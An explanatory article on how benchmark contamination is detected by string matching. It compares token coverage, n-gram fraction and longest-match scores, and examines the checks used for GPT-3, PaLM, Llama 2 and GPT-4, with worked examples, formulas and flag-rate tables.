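# Longest Unbroken Match or Total N-gram Overlap: Two Ways to Flag Contaminated Benchmark Items

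## What is a contaminated benchmark item, and why does the matching rule matter?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known correct answers that researchers use to score and compare language models. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. A benchmark item is one question or task with its answer. The score is usually the share of items that a model gets right. Readers take it as a measure of ability, so they expect a model with a high score on GSM8K to do about as well on new arithmetic problems.

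That inference may fail if the model has already seen the questions. A language model learns from a training corpus, an enormous body of text that comes largely from the web, where benchmarks also appear. An item whose text was in the corpus is contaminated. In *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) collected 566 reports covering 91 datasets from researchers who had looked for contamination, some of whom found none.

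### Searching a corpus for a question

Training corpora are too large for anyone to read in full. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open-source models, states that one part of the training text contains about 6.75 trillion tokens in 7.75 billion documents. Tokens are the units into which software splits text for a model, such as words or pieces of words. Developers therefore use a program to search for strings that benchmark items share with the corpus. The program typically splits each item into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and checks whether the same runs occur in the corpus. For example, the phrase "a dozen large eggs" contains two 3-grams, "a dozen large" and "dozen large eggs". A stretch of the item that also occurs in the corpus is called a match.

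With a small n, the search matches a lot of ordinary English unrelated to the benchmark, while with a large n it can miss a copy in which a few words were changed. Studies also differ in what they count. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024), which compared several matching rules and favoured the longest match, counts tokens. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), on synthetic textbooks as training data, counts English words, with each Chinese character as half a unit. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for strings of 50 characters. Thirteen words are usually a longer string than thirteen tokens, so two studies that both report "13-gram" matches may have applied different tests.

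### How test items get into the corpus

Many corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on the code site GitHub. Xu and colleagues built a search index over 46 terabytes of such text and traced some of the matching benchmark questions back to the pages that contained them. They found four ways these matches arose. Some benchmarks took their items from the internet, as with the problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the software bugs in SWE-bench. Other benchmarks and online quizzes reuse existing items, as happened with GSM8K. Blogs and research papers print items as examples, which is how GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, leaked. Sometimes a benchmark question coincides with text that was already online, as in a case from MMLU.

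*K2-Horizon* adds two routes to contamination that matter more as developers train on less raw web text: synthetic data that a model generated from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include a benchmark's test portion by mistake or design. Keeping a benchmark offline gives limited protection. New benchmarks spread quickly through code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, and even access-restricted ones may enter training data indirectly, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of how well benchmarks measure what they claim to, considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith.

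Benchmarks become more contaminated over time. Xu and colleagues found no heavily matched GPQA questions in the two older corpora they searched, whose text ends in 2020 and 2022, but they found a few in web crawls from early 2025.

String matching finds only some contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) separates direct contamination, where the item itself reached the corpus, from derivative contamination, where only its source material did. Its example of derivative contamination is a private genomics benchmark that experts wrote from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the model had been trained on the reports, which no string search for the questions would reveal. A search can also miss direct contamination if the copy is a paraphrase or a translation. These cases probably do not all help a model equally. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination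 from a model's internal activity, says that verbatim items, paraphrases, source documents and discussions of a benchmark each inflate scores by a different mechanism and to a different degree.

### Removal before training, flagging after it

Developers use the same string search for two jobs. Before training, they can find the documents in the corpus that contain benchmark text and delete them. After training, they can no longer remove that text from the training data, so they flag the benchmark items that match the corpus as contaminated and score the model again on the remaining items, called the clean subset. If the model scores 80% on the whole benchmark and 74% on the clean subset, the six-point gap is an estimate of how much contamination inflated the score. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied a 13-gram search to the same four corpora in both ways, removing documents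 from the training data and items from the benchmark.

Errors do far less harm in the first job. The developers of *K2-Horizon* had deleted 88,625 whole documents at the time of their tally. In their worst affected dataset, 0.026% of documents matched. Even if many of those had been uncontaminated, losing them would hardly have affected the model. A developer can therefore use a loose matching rule here. *Beyond Rephrasing* deliberately does so, labelling a document contaminated if it finds one shared 13-gram, and it treats its counts as upper bounds on the true leakage.

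A benchmark has few items to spare. HumanEval contains 164 tasks, and the 2024 AIME set contains 30 problems. Twenty mistaken flags would remove about an eighth of HumanEval, and the remaining tasks might be easier or harder than those removed. A rule that works well for deleting documents can therefore work poorly for flagging benchmark items, even with the same n.

Flagging items is still useful after the developer has cleaned the corpus, because cleaning is incomplete. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its filter will not find paraphrased or translated items, and Singh and colleagues say that attempts at removal are never perfect. Flagging also needs no new training run, so outside researchers can do it if they can search the corpus. The dispute over whether to add up matching fragments or take the longest one is mainly about flagging.

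### What a wrong flag does to the estimate

Flagging is meant to isolate the items that gave the model an undue advantage, meaning that having seen them made it do better than it would have on new items of the same kind. A false positive is a flagged item that gave no such advantage. A false negative is an item that gave an advantage but that the rule left in the clean subset.

False positives often come from common language. One question in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, begins "Where do you buy vegetables?". Xu and colleagues found those words on a web page among unrelated lines of dialogue, without the answer options. Long matches can also be false positives. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, lists 13-word runs that recur throughout exam material, such as "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii". The developers tried to exempt such phrases from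 their removal filter. The report also gives an example of a 13-word match inside a puzzle about ten oarsmen and their average weight, which is specific enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

One estimate of how common empty matches are comes from Xu and colleagues, who had a language model sort their heavily matched questions. Depending on the corpus, it judged that 1 to 3 percent were chance resemblances and that in another 11 to 30 percent the corpus contained the question but not the correct answer. The share of chance resemblances would presumably be higher under a more lenient test, since this one required at least four fifths of a question's 50-character strings to occur in the corpus. The questions found without their correct answers are harder to classify, because the matched text does not show whether a model gains anything from having read them.

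An invented example shows how the two errors affect the estimate. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions, two of which leaked. The model answers both leaked questions and four of the other eight correctly, so it scores 60%. Without the leak, it would have answered about half of the ten correctly, so the true inflation is about ten percentage points.

| What the rule flags | Clean subset | Score on it | Estimated inflation |
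|---|---|---|---|
| Both leaked questions | 4 right of 8 | 50% | 10 points |
| Only one of them (a false negative) | 5 right of 9 | 56% | 4 points |
| Both, and an unleaked question that the model got right (a false positive) | 3 right of 7 | 43% | 17 points |
| Both, and an unleaked question that the model got wrong (a false positive) | 4 right of 7 | 57% | 3 points |

The false negative lowers the estimate, because a question the model had seen raises the supposedly clean score. The false positive can raise or lower it. Matching rules tend to flag questions with common wording and long questions, which offer more text to match. If the model finds such questions easier or harder than the rest, false positives bias the estimate. If a rule picked its false positives at random, the two bottom rows would balance out over many items, and the estimate would only be noisier because the clean subset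 would be smaller. False positives also always inflate the reported share of contaminated items, a figure that developers often publish by itself.

### Adding up the fragments, or taking the longest

A search usually finds only parts of an item in the corpus, so researchers have to decide how much overlap counts as contamination. One family of rules measures how much of the item all the matched fragments cover together, wherever in the corpus they come from. The other measures only the longest unbroken match. Both flag the item if the result exceeds a threshold that the researcher sets.

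Consider a question of 43 words:

> Anna went to the store to buy a dozen eggs and some jam. The jam cost twice as much as the eggs, which were three dollars. Anna paid with a twenty dollar bill at the till. How much money does she have left?

Suppose first that this question never leaked, and that the search ignores matches shorter than six words. It might find "went to the store to buy a dozen eggs" in a short story, "cost twice as much as the" in a product review, "paid with a twenty dollar bill" in a police report and "how much money does she have left" on a worksheet with different numbers. Together these fragments cover 28 of the question's 43 words, or 65%, while the longest covers nine, or 21%. With a threshold of one half, a rule that adds up fragments flags the question. A longest-match rule correctly doesn't, since no page contained the problem or its answer of eleven dollars.

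Suppose instead that a homework site had reprinted the whole problem with its solution, but changed Anna to Maria and the jam to honey. Each changed word breaks the match. The remaining pieces cover 38 words, or 88%, and the longest, from "paid" to the end, covers 16 words, or 37%. With the same threshold, the adding-up rule again flags the question, this time correctly, and the longest-match rule misses a real leak.

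The adding-up rule tends to produce false positives when an item consists of stock phrases, while the longest-match rule tends to produce false negatives when a copy has small edits. Whether either rule is too strict or too lenient also depends on its threshold. The adding-up rule would have judged both cases correctly with a threshold of three quarters, as would the longest-match rule with a threshold of three tenths.

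Singh and colleagues proposed their longest-match score to reduce the first kind of mistake. They wanted to avoid giving a high score to an item whose fragments come from different places in the corpus, and they point to template-like wording in GSM8K such as "to make every square inch of the". Deciding whether that gain outweighs the leaks the rule may miss requires evidence about the model's behaviour as well as the text, because the better rule is the one that more accurately picks out the items on which the model had an undue advantage.

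## How does each rule turn matches into a score?

A string search produces a list of matches for each benchmark item. To decide which items to flag, a developer has to reduce each list to a single number, which Singh and colleagues call a contamination score. The score runs from 0 for an item with no matches to 1 for an item that matches completely. Singh and colleagues compared four ways of calculating it. They adapted three from earlier reports on language models and added the longest-match score.

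### The four formulas

Suppose an item has T tokens, and the search finds runs of tokens in it that also occur in the corpus, with lengths m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on. A run counts as a match only if it has at least n tokens, where the researcher chooses n.

Token coverage is the share of the item's tokens that lie in at least one match. It equals the total length of the runs divided by T. If two runs overlap, the tokens they share count once.

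The n-gram fraction is the share of the item's n-grams that occur in the corpus. A run of m tokens contains m − n + 1 n-grams, because an n-gram can start at any token in the run except the last n − 1. Likewise, an item of T tokens contains T − n + 1 n-grams.

The longest-match score is the length of the longest run divided by T. The other runs don't count at all.

The remaining score is a version of token coverage computed after extending each match as far as possible, allowing a few mismatched tokens.

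| Score | Name in the 2024 comparison | Formula | Ignores case and punctuation | Extends matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token coverage | TOKEN-MATCH | (m₁ + m₂ + …) / T | Yes | No |
| N-gram fraction | NGRAM-MATCH | [(m₁ − n + 1) + (m₂ − n + 1) + …] / (T − n + 1) | Yes | No |
| Token coverage after extension | TOKEN-EXTEND | (m₁ + m₂ + …) / T | No | Yes |
| Longest-match score | LONGEST-MATCH | largest m / T | No | Yes |

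Singh and colleagues trace TOKEN-MATCH to the developers of GPT-3 at OpenAI, NGRAM-MATCH to the developers of PaLM at Google, and TOKEN-EXTEND to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on that model. For TOKEN-MATCH and NGRAM-MATCH, they lowercased the text and removed punctuation before searching. They left the text unchanged for the other two rules, which tolerate some mismatches and so can allow for small differences in formatting.

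T depends on what the researcher includes in the item. For multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, Singh and colleagues appended the correct option to the prompt, so a match can lie in the question, lie in the answer, or span both. None of the formulas gives extra weight to a match that contains the answer.

### Two items that the scores rank differently

For example, if two items are each 40 tokens long and n = 8, each item contains 33 n-grams. Item A has a single match of 20 tokens, and item B has four separate matches of eight tokens each.

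| Score | Item A: one run of 20 | Item B: four runs of 8 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token coverage | 20/40 = 0.50 | 32/40 = 0.80 | B |
| N-gram fraction | 13/33 = 0.39 | 4/33 = 0.12 | A |
| Longest-match score | 20/40 = 0.50 | 8/40 = 0.20 | A |

At a threshold of 0.3, token coverage flags both items, while the n-gram fraction and the longest-match score flag only A. At a threshold of 0.6, token coverage flags only B, and the other two scores flag neither item.

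Token coverage and the n-gram fraction both add up fragments, yet they rank the items in opposite orders. An 8-token run contains one 8-gram, whereas a 20-token run contains 13. If an item has k separate runs that cover M tokens in total, the number of matched n-grams is M − k(n − 1). Each run has n − 1 fewer n-grams than tokens, or seven fewer in this example, so the n-gram fraction falls when the same amount of matched text is split into more runs. Singh and colleagues note that a 9-token match counts as two 8-grams and so gets twice the score of an 8-token match. Its token coverage is only an eighth higher.

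The n-gram fraction uses all the fragments but favours unbroken runs, so a division between scores that add up fragments and the longest match is misleading.

The scores also differ when a leaked copy contains small edits. Suppose a web page reproduced a 40-token item with only the 20th token changed. The search would find one run of 19 tokens and one of 20. The edit would barely lower token coverage, to 39/40 (0.98), but it would lower the n-gram fraction to 25/33 (0.76) and halve the longest-match score to 20/40 (0.50). If every eighth token were changed instead, five in all, every score would be zero because no run would be longer than seven tokens.

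### Finding matches with hashes

Comparing each item directly with trillions of tokens would take too long, so the program Singh and colleagues used for TOKEN-MATCH and NGRAM-MATCH splits the corpus and the benchmark into tokens and computes a hash for every n-gram in both. A hash is a number calculated from the n-gram's content. Identical n-grams always have the same hash, and with a suitable formula, different n-grams very rarely share one.

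They used a rolling hash, which lets the program calculate each hash from the previous one. For example, suppose four consecutive tokens have the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 1, and the program hashes three tokens at a time by reading their numbers as digits. The first 3-gram gives 314. To move one token along, the program subtracts 300, multiplies the remaining 14 by ten and adds 1, which gives 141. This takes the same few operations whether an n-gram has three tokens or twenty. Real programs work with larger numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number, so the hashes don't grow too long to store.

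The program then looks for hashes that occur in both the benchmark and the corpus. For a 40-token item with n = 8, this gives 33 yes-or-no results, one for each n-gram. These results are enough to calculate token coverage and the n-gram fraction. The researcher can also require an n-gram to occur several times in the corpus before it counts. Singh and colleagues tried minimum counts from 1 to 100.

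Knowing which n-grams appear in the corpus is not enough to establish how long an unbroken match is. Suppose a search with n = 6 words looks for the phrase "went to the store to buy a". One document in the corpus contains "he went to the store to buy milk", and another contains "I ran to the store to buy a lamp". Both of the phrase's 6-grams, "went to the store to buy" and "to the store to buy a", produce hits. Because the hits are adjacent in the benchmark item, they look like a 7-word match, but neither document contains those seven words in a row. A table that stores only hashes doesn't record which document each hit came from.

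Neighbouring n-grams share all but one token, so hits from two different documents are less likely to join up by mistake. With n = 8, this mistake requires both documents to contain the same seven tokens. Such overlap is rare in distinctive text but common in stock phrases, which a longest-match rule is supposed to discount.

The problem is worse if the table stores only n-grams that don't overlap. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) builds a compact table of this kind for the Pile, a large public training corpus. It joins hits whose positions in the searched text are exactly n characters apart. In its example, the corpus contains the letters a to n in alphabetical order, and the table stores the 4-grams "bcde", "fghi" and "jklm". A search for "fghibcde" would report a complete match, although the corpus contains those two 4-grams only in the opposite order.

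Marone and Van Durme consider such errors very unlikely when several long n-grams join up. To test this, they searched the table for paragraphs from *New York Times* articles published about three years after the Pile. They found isolated hits but no joined ones. However, their n-grams were 50 characters long, and eight tokens of English are usually shorter. Shorter strings recur far more often by chance. They found that 1.6% of the 50-character strings in a large part of the Pile also occurred elsewhere in that part, compared with 7.5% of 25-character strings and 79% of 10-character strings.

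### Extending a match from a seed

To measure an unbroken match reliably, the program has to return to the text around each hit. For TOKEN-EXTEND and LONGEST-MATCH, Singh and colleagues used a method similar to BLAST, a program with which biologists search for related DNA and protein sequences. It works as follows:

1. The program finds a seed, meaning eight consecutive tokens that occur in both the item and the corpus.
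2. At that place in the corpus, it compares the next token to the right with the next token in the item. If they agree, the match grows by one token and the program compares the next pair.
3. It does the same to the left.
4. It stops in each direction when it reaches the end of the text or more mismatches than the researcher allows.
5. It records the full length of the match. TOKEN-EXTEND then counts every token that lies in any recorded match, and LONGEST-MATCH keeps only the longest one.

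Every token in an extended match comes from the same place in the corpus, so this method can't join hits from different documents. It is still in use in *K2-Horizon*, which also starts from a matching 8-gram and extends it token by token. *Llama 2* instead found the full lengths of its matches with a suffix array. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it, so all occurrences of a string are next to each other. Finding all matches of ten or more tokens took about seven hours on an estimated 1,500 processor cores.

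Extending a match makes it harder to say how often the match occurs. An 8-token seed might appear ten times in the corpus, while the 16-token match extended from it appears once. Singh and colleagues therefore applied minimum counts only to the scores computed without extending matches.

In one example from GSM8K, a boy has to assemble "57 cars and 73 motorcycles". The closest text in the corpus was "84 cars and 73 motorcycles". The first numbers differ, so the match covers only "cars and 73 motorcycles", which gave a longest-match score of 0.115. These four words met the minimum of eight tokens because software can split numbers and uncommon words into several tokens.

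### Allowing for mismatches

The skip budget is the number of mismatches the program tolerates. It can greatly affect the longest-match score of an edited copy. In the reprint of Anna's problem, where Anna became Maria and jam became honey, the longest unbroken match ran from "paid" to the end and covered 37% of the words. With a skip budget of one, the program can skip the name before "paid" and continue left until it reaches "honey". The match then spans 28 words, or 65%, including the changed name, which is enough to meet a threshold of one half. With a budget of three, it spans 42 words, or 98%.

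The budget covers only substitutions, where one token replaces another. If the homework site had written "Maria Lopez paid" where the original has "Anna paid", the extra word would put all the earlier words out of alignment. Going left from "paid", the program would compare "Lopez" with "Anna", then "Maria" with "dollars", then "dollars" with "three". These mismatches would use up any small budget within a few words, even though the two texts are almost the same. Singh and colleagues suspect this is one reason the budget's size had little effect in their comparison.

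A skip budget also can't help without a seed. The copy in which every eighth token was different would still score zero, because the program would never find eight matching tokens in a row to start from.

Allowing mismatches also creates a small risk of exaggerating a match, because a program could use its last allowed mismatches to add unrelated tokens at the end. *Llama 2* allowed four mismatches but avoided this by permitting none in a match's first ten tokens or at its end.

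### What follows from the definitions

Some differences between the rules follow from arithmetic alone, so they appear with any corpus and any model, provided the scores use the same matches. That requires the same version of the text, the same n and the same skip budget. In the 2024 comparison, TOKEN-EXTEND and LONGEST-MATCH share one set of matches, and TOKEN-MATCH and NGRAM-MATCH share another, so these differences are guaranteed only within each pair. The version of the text matters because removing punctuation can create a match between texts that differ only in their commas. It can also destroy a match, because eight matching tokens that include two commas shrink to six, too few for an 8-gram.

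The longest-match score can never be higher than token coverage, because token coverage adds up all the matches, including the longest. At equal thresholds, token coverage therefore flags every item that the longest-match rule flags, and may flag others. The two scores are equal when an item has only one match. When it has k matches, token coverage can be up to k times as high, as with Item B, where four matches give 0.80 and the longest gives 0.20.

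A developer who switches from token coverage to the longest match and keeps the same threshold will therefore flag the same number of items or fewer. A drop in that number is no evidence that the new rule is more accurate, because missing real leaks would also lower it.

The subset relation can fail when the thresholds differ. Token coverage with a threshold of 0.6 flags only Item B, while the longest-match score with a threshold of 0.3 flags only Item A. The relation also does not extend to the n-gram fraction, which can flag either more or fewer items than the longest-match score at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.45, the longest-match rule flags Item A, which scores 0.50, but the n-gram rule does not, because the item's n-gram fraction is only 0.39. In the copy with one changed token, the n-gram fraction is higher than the longest-match score, at 0.76 compared with 0.50.

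At a threshold of zero, these differences disappear. Token coverage, n-gram fraction and longest-match score are all above zero exactly when an item has at least one match, so all the rules flag the same items. A somewhat higher threshold can have the same effect as zero for the longest-match score, because the lowest possible score above zero is n/T. For a 40-token item with n = 8, that is 0.20, so any threshold below 0.20 flags the item if it has a match.

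Some contamination checks, including GPT-3's, flagged an item if even one n-gram from it occurred in the corpus. This any-match rule is equivalent to requiring a longest match of at least n tokens, because a matching n-gram is an unbroken match of n tokens, and any longer match contains one. The equivalence holds only if the program checks every n-gram in the item. A check that samples only a few strings, as GPT-4's did, can miss the part that matches.

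An any-match rule is also a token-coverage rule with a threshold of zero. It belongs to both families, so evidence about it does not by itself favour either adding up fragments or taking the longest one.

An any-match rule with n = 13 requires a 13-token match regardless of the item's length. A longest-match score with a threshold of 0.2 requires at least nine matching tokens in a 40-token item but at least 41 in a 200-token item. A long item has more places for a chance match of 13 tokens, so the any-match rule is more likely to flag it by mistake. The longest-match score reduces that risk but may miss a leak that reproduces only one important sentence of a long item.

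### Reasons for counting only one match

Item B shows why Singh and colleagues did not want to add up fragments from unrelated documents. If four documents each contain eight of its tokens, the model may never have seen the item itself, yet token coverage gives it a score of 0.80.

*Llama 2* had raised the same concern a year earlier. It says that an item can appear contaminated when its matches are scattered across the training data, even though the model is then very unlikely to have seen the item whole. The developers still added up matches, but they repeated their analysis with minimum match lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. A ten-token minimum also separates the two items in the example, because Item B's coverage falls from 0.80 to zero while Item A's remains 0.50.

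A higher minimum can miss copies of short items. If the minimum is 20 tokens, a 15-token question can't have a match, even if the corpus contains a perfect copy of it. With n = 8, the longest-match score for the same copy would be 1, because it measures the match relative to the length of the item. A rule with a higher minimum can also still add up long matches from different documents.

Singh and colleagues' other reason for counting only the longest match is that some benchmarks contain many items made from the same sentence template. They mention the phrase "is to the left of the red ball" from WorldSense, a benchmark of questions about how objects are arranged. If an item contains several such phrases, the longest-match score counts only one, so additional short ones can't raise it.

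Counting only the longest match limits the effect of stock phrases but does not remove it, since a stock phrase can itself be the longest match. Singh and colleagues found such false positives in arithmetic problems, with matches such as "a mosaic with chips of", and excluded them by raising the threshold above zero.

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), which applied the PaLM and Llama 2 definitions to training documents, makes a related criticism. It argues that the same tokens can have different meanings in different contexts, so relying on repetition alone can wrongly class text as contaminated. This applies to a single match as well as to several, although the figures from the Pile suggest that chance repetition is much rarer for longer strings.

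Some earlier evidence suggests that the longest match works well for recognising exact copies. Marone and Van Durme divided the length of the longest match by the length of the text they were looking for, which is essentially the longest-match score, and classified a text as part of the Pile if the result exceeded 0.9. In a test with passages from the Pile and recent newspaper articles, this rule classified every passage correctly. But the test was easy because every passage from the Pile was a verbatim copy, so it didn't measure how the score handles edited copies, where adding up fragments has the advantage.

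A developer can address the concern about unrelated documents without discarding all but one match. A search that extends matches can also record which document each came from, so the developer could add up the matches within each document and use the highest total as the score. In the version of Anna's problem that never leaked, each stock phrase came from a different document, so the score would be 21%. In the edited reprint, all the matches came from the same page, so it would be 88%. A threshold of one half would classify both correctly, without a skip budget. The tool in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another family of open models, similarly groups nearby hits within one training document. A very long document could still contain many unrelated matches, so this rule would have to limit how far apart they may be.

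Even a long match from a single document may give a model no advantage. *Llama 2* repeats a point PaLM's developers made about BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The passages are copied word for word from the web, but the questions and answers are not. If the passage makes up most of an item, both token coverage and the longest-match score will be high, even though the model has seen neither the question nor its answer.

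## How many items have these rules flagged, and was GPT-4's check a longest-match rule?

The formulas show which rule flags more items when everything else is the same, but published flag rates rarely allow that comparison. Between 2020 and 2023, the developers of GPT-3, PaLM, Llama 2 and GPT-4 each searched a different corpus with a different rule, and they flagged anywhere from none of a benchmark to almost all of it.

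| Model | What the program looked for | When it flagged an item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Runs of 8 to 13 words | One run matched |
| PaLM | Runs of 8 tokens | More than 70% of the item's runs matched |
| Llama 2 | Runs of 10 or more tokens, with up to four mismatches | At least 20%, or at least 80%, of the item's tokens lay in matches |
| GPT-4 | Strings of 50 characters | One of three randomly chosen strings matched |

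### GPT-3: one match was enough

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the rule OpenAI used for GPT-3. OpenAI flagged an item if it shared a single run of N words with any training document, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing. It set N for each benchmark at the fifth percentile of item length in words, but kept it between 8 and 13 except on a few artificial word puzzles. Singh and colleagues trace token coverage to GPT-3, but OpenAI's rule did not depend on how much of the item matched. OpenAI deliberately accepted false positives because it wanted a clean subset it could trust.

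| Benchmark | N | Items | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 13 | 7,353 | 7,315 | 99% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 13 | 11,873 | 11,136 | 94% |
| DROP | 13 | 9,536 | 8,898 | 93% |
| ReCoRD | 13 | 10,000 | 6,110 | 61% |
| Winograd | 9 | 273 | 164 | 60% |
| PIQA | 8 | 1,838 | 526 | 29% |
| HellaSwag | 13 | 10,042 | 152 | 2% |
| Winogrande | 13 | 1,267 | 0 | 0% |

The top three are reading-comprehension benchmarks, where each item includes a passage and a question about it. In every match the researchers inspected from these three, the corpus contained the passage but not the question and its answer. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a rule that needs only one matching 13-word run will flag nearly every item, whether or not the questions leaked.

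The rule also flagged items wrongly for other reasons. In a German–English translation benchmark, it flagged 25% of items, but the matches were in one language only, mostly snippets of news, and none included both a sentence and its translation. In a puzzle where the model has to remove stray symbols from a word, the rule flagged 86% of items because the search ignored symbols and so looked for the word with them already removed.

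The rule did much better on the Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, than on three other benchmarks, where it was entirely wrong as far as anyone checked. The researchers confirmed by hand that 132 schemas, about four fifths of the 164 flagged, were in the corpus, though in a different format. (Elsewhere the paper gives the flag rate as 45%, or about 123 schemas. That is fewer than the 132 confirmed, so 164 is probably the right count.)

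The rates are also somewhat too high because the researchers compared the benchmarks with their whole corpus, although GPT-3 trained on only 40% of the filtered Common Crawl documents. Some flags must therefore come from matches with documents that GPT-3 never trained on.

Singh and colleagues misreport some of these figures in a summary of earlier work. They list DROP and PIQA together at 89% to 93%. DROP's rate is 93%, but PIQA's is 29%, which *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), the report on Google's FLAN model, repeats correctly. The 89 may have come from a neighbouring column, because GPT-3 answered 89.9% of the flagged PIQA items correctly. The summary also gives flag rates of up to 99.66% for GLaM, another Google model, but that is the share of Winogrande that GLaM's developers counted as clean.

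### The same rule on another corpus

*GLaM* (2021) applied GPT-3's method to a corpus of more than 1.6 trillion tokens. Both teams searched for items from ANLI, in which the model judges whether a statement follows from a short text; ARC, a set of school science questions; and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage.

| Benchmark | Flagged in GPT-3's corpus | Flagged in GLaM's corpus |
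|---|---|---|
| ANLI, first round | 20% of 1,000 test items | 96% of 1,000 validation items |
| ARC Easy | 4% of 2,268 test items | 32% of 570 validation items |
| LAMBADA | 43% of 5,153 test items | 22% of 5,153 test items |
| Winogrande | 0% of 1,267 validation items | 0.3% of 1,767 test items |

The share of ANLI items flagged rose nearly fivefold from the GPT-3 paper to the FLAN paper, though both used the same kind of rule. The papers checked different portions of the benchmark, but the GPT-3 paper had found similar rates in test and validation portions generally, so the more likely cause is FLAN's corpus, which was almost five times the size of GPT-3's. The FLAN paper warned that its check might produce more false positives because a larger corpus offers more chances for coincidental matches.

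Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because LAMBADA's rate halved in the larger corpus. The choice of books and websites in a corpus presumably matters too.

### PaLM and Llama 2: a share of the item

According to Singh and colleagues, PaLM's developers flagged an item if more than 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the corpus. The summary table in the same study lists 13 tokens instead of eight and gives flag rates of 20% to 85% across ten benchmarks. For GLaM, that table appears to list the share of clean items as the flag rate, so PaLM's range may contain the same mistake.

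PaLM's 70% rule is stricter than it sounds. A 40-token item has 33 8-grams, and at least 24 of them must match. A single run of 31 matching tokens is enough, but two runs would need 38 tokens between them, and three would need 45, more than the item has. A 200-token item can reach 70% with up to eight runs, but they must average at least 24 tokens. So the rule counts matches from separate passages, but it won't flag an item made of scattered stock phrases.

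*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* scored training documents by how much of them appeared in a benchmark, and found that almost none met PaLM's rule. With SQuAD as the benchmark and a threshold of 70%, PaLM's rule flagged 0.04% of documents and Llama 2's flagged 76%. PaLM's rule used 4-grams and Llama 2's used 6-grams, so PaLM's should have been easier to meet.

The formulas alone probably don't explain such a wide gap. A run of six tokens contains three 4-grams, and longer runs contain more per token. If 70% of a document's tokens lie in runs of at least six, then at least 35% of its 4-grams match. Yet even at a threshold of 50%, PaLM's rule flagged only 0.08% of documents. Either nearly all the matches were very short, or the rules differed in another way, such as how they treated mismatches or how much text they scored at once. Still, two rules that both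 add up fragments can give results that differ more than a thousandfold.

Llama 2's developers sorted items into four overlapping subsets using two thresholds for token coverage. They called items with less than 20% of their tokens in matches "clean" and the rest "not clean". They called items with at least 80% "dirty" and the rest "not dirty". They published rates only for HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, and MMLU, because they did not find sufficient evidence that contamination had affected other benchmarks. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, 15% to 26% of items were not clean and 8% to 11% were dirty.

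For these rates, the developers had settled on a minimum match length of 40 tokens for HellaSwag and 50 for MMLU, not the ten stated in the summary. Matches that long are seldom stock phrases, so the totals here were made up of substantial pieces of copied text.

A high threshold doesn't solve the problem of copied passages. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training corpora, applied the 80% threshold to its own data. BoolQ and SQuAD appeared highly contaminated, but the project's model did slightly better once the flagged items were removed. GPT-3's any-match rule had also flagged 60% of BoolQ and 94% of SQuAD.

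### What GPT-4's check measured

GPT-4's check searched for fairly long unbroken strings, so it is easy to mistake for a longest-match rule. It worked as follows:

1. OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the benchmark items and the training text, leaving only letters and digits.
2. From each item, the program drew three strings of 50 characters at random. If the item had fewer than 50 characters, the program used all of it.
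3. It flagged the item if any of the three strings occurred in a training document.
4. OpenAI discarded the flagged items and scored GPT-4 again on the others.

No step in GPT-4's check measures the length of a match. The program checks only whether each string matches, so it treats an item that leaked in full the same as an item with one coincidental match. *Latxa* (2024), a report on language models for Basque, measured the longest match by searching for each item at its full length and then for shorter and shorter runs, down to a single word. It reported the lengths of the longest matches instead of flagging items, because its benchmarks' items varied too much in length for one cut-off.

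If GPT-4's program had checked every 50-character string in an item, the check would have been a complete any-match rule, which is equivalent to requiring a longest match of at least 50 characters. Because it sampled, its result depends on how many of the item's strings match. An item of L characters contains L − 49 strings of 50 characters, and a match of m characters contains m − 49 of them. With matches of lengths m₁, m₂ and so on, each at least 50 characters long, the share of strings that match is

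f = [(m₁ − 49) + (m₂ − 49) + …] / (L − 49)

and the chance that at least one of three independent draws hits is

P = 1 − (1 − f)³.

The first formula is the n-gram fraction with n = 50 characters. GPT-4's check therefore takes a small random sample of the quantity that PaLM's rule calculates in full, though the two use different units.

This can reverse the order that a longest-match rule would give. Suppose two items each have 500 characters, and therefore 451 possible strings. The first has one match of 150 characters, which contains 101 strings. The second has three separate matches of 100 characters, which contain 153 strings in total and could come from three unrelated documents. A longest-match rule would rank the first item higher, but the check flags it 53% of the time and the second 71% of the time.

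GPT-4's check flagged an item if any of the strings sampled from it matched the training data. It used unbroken strings, as all these rules do to some extent, but it didn't find the longest match or rank items by its length.

### What three draws miss

Searching with samples takes less compute, but whether an item is flagged then depends heavily on chance. The probability of flagging a 500-character item with one match is as follows.

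| Length of the match | Matching strings, out of 451 | Chance that the check flags the item |
|---|---|---|
| 49 characters | 0 | 0% |
| 50 characters | 1 | 0.7% |
| 100 characters | 51 | 30% |
| 150 characters | 101 | 53% |
| 250 characters | 201 | 83% |
| 400 characters | 351 | 99% |
| 500 characters | 451 | 100% |

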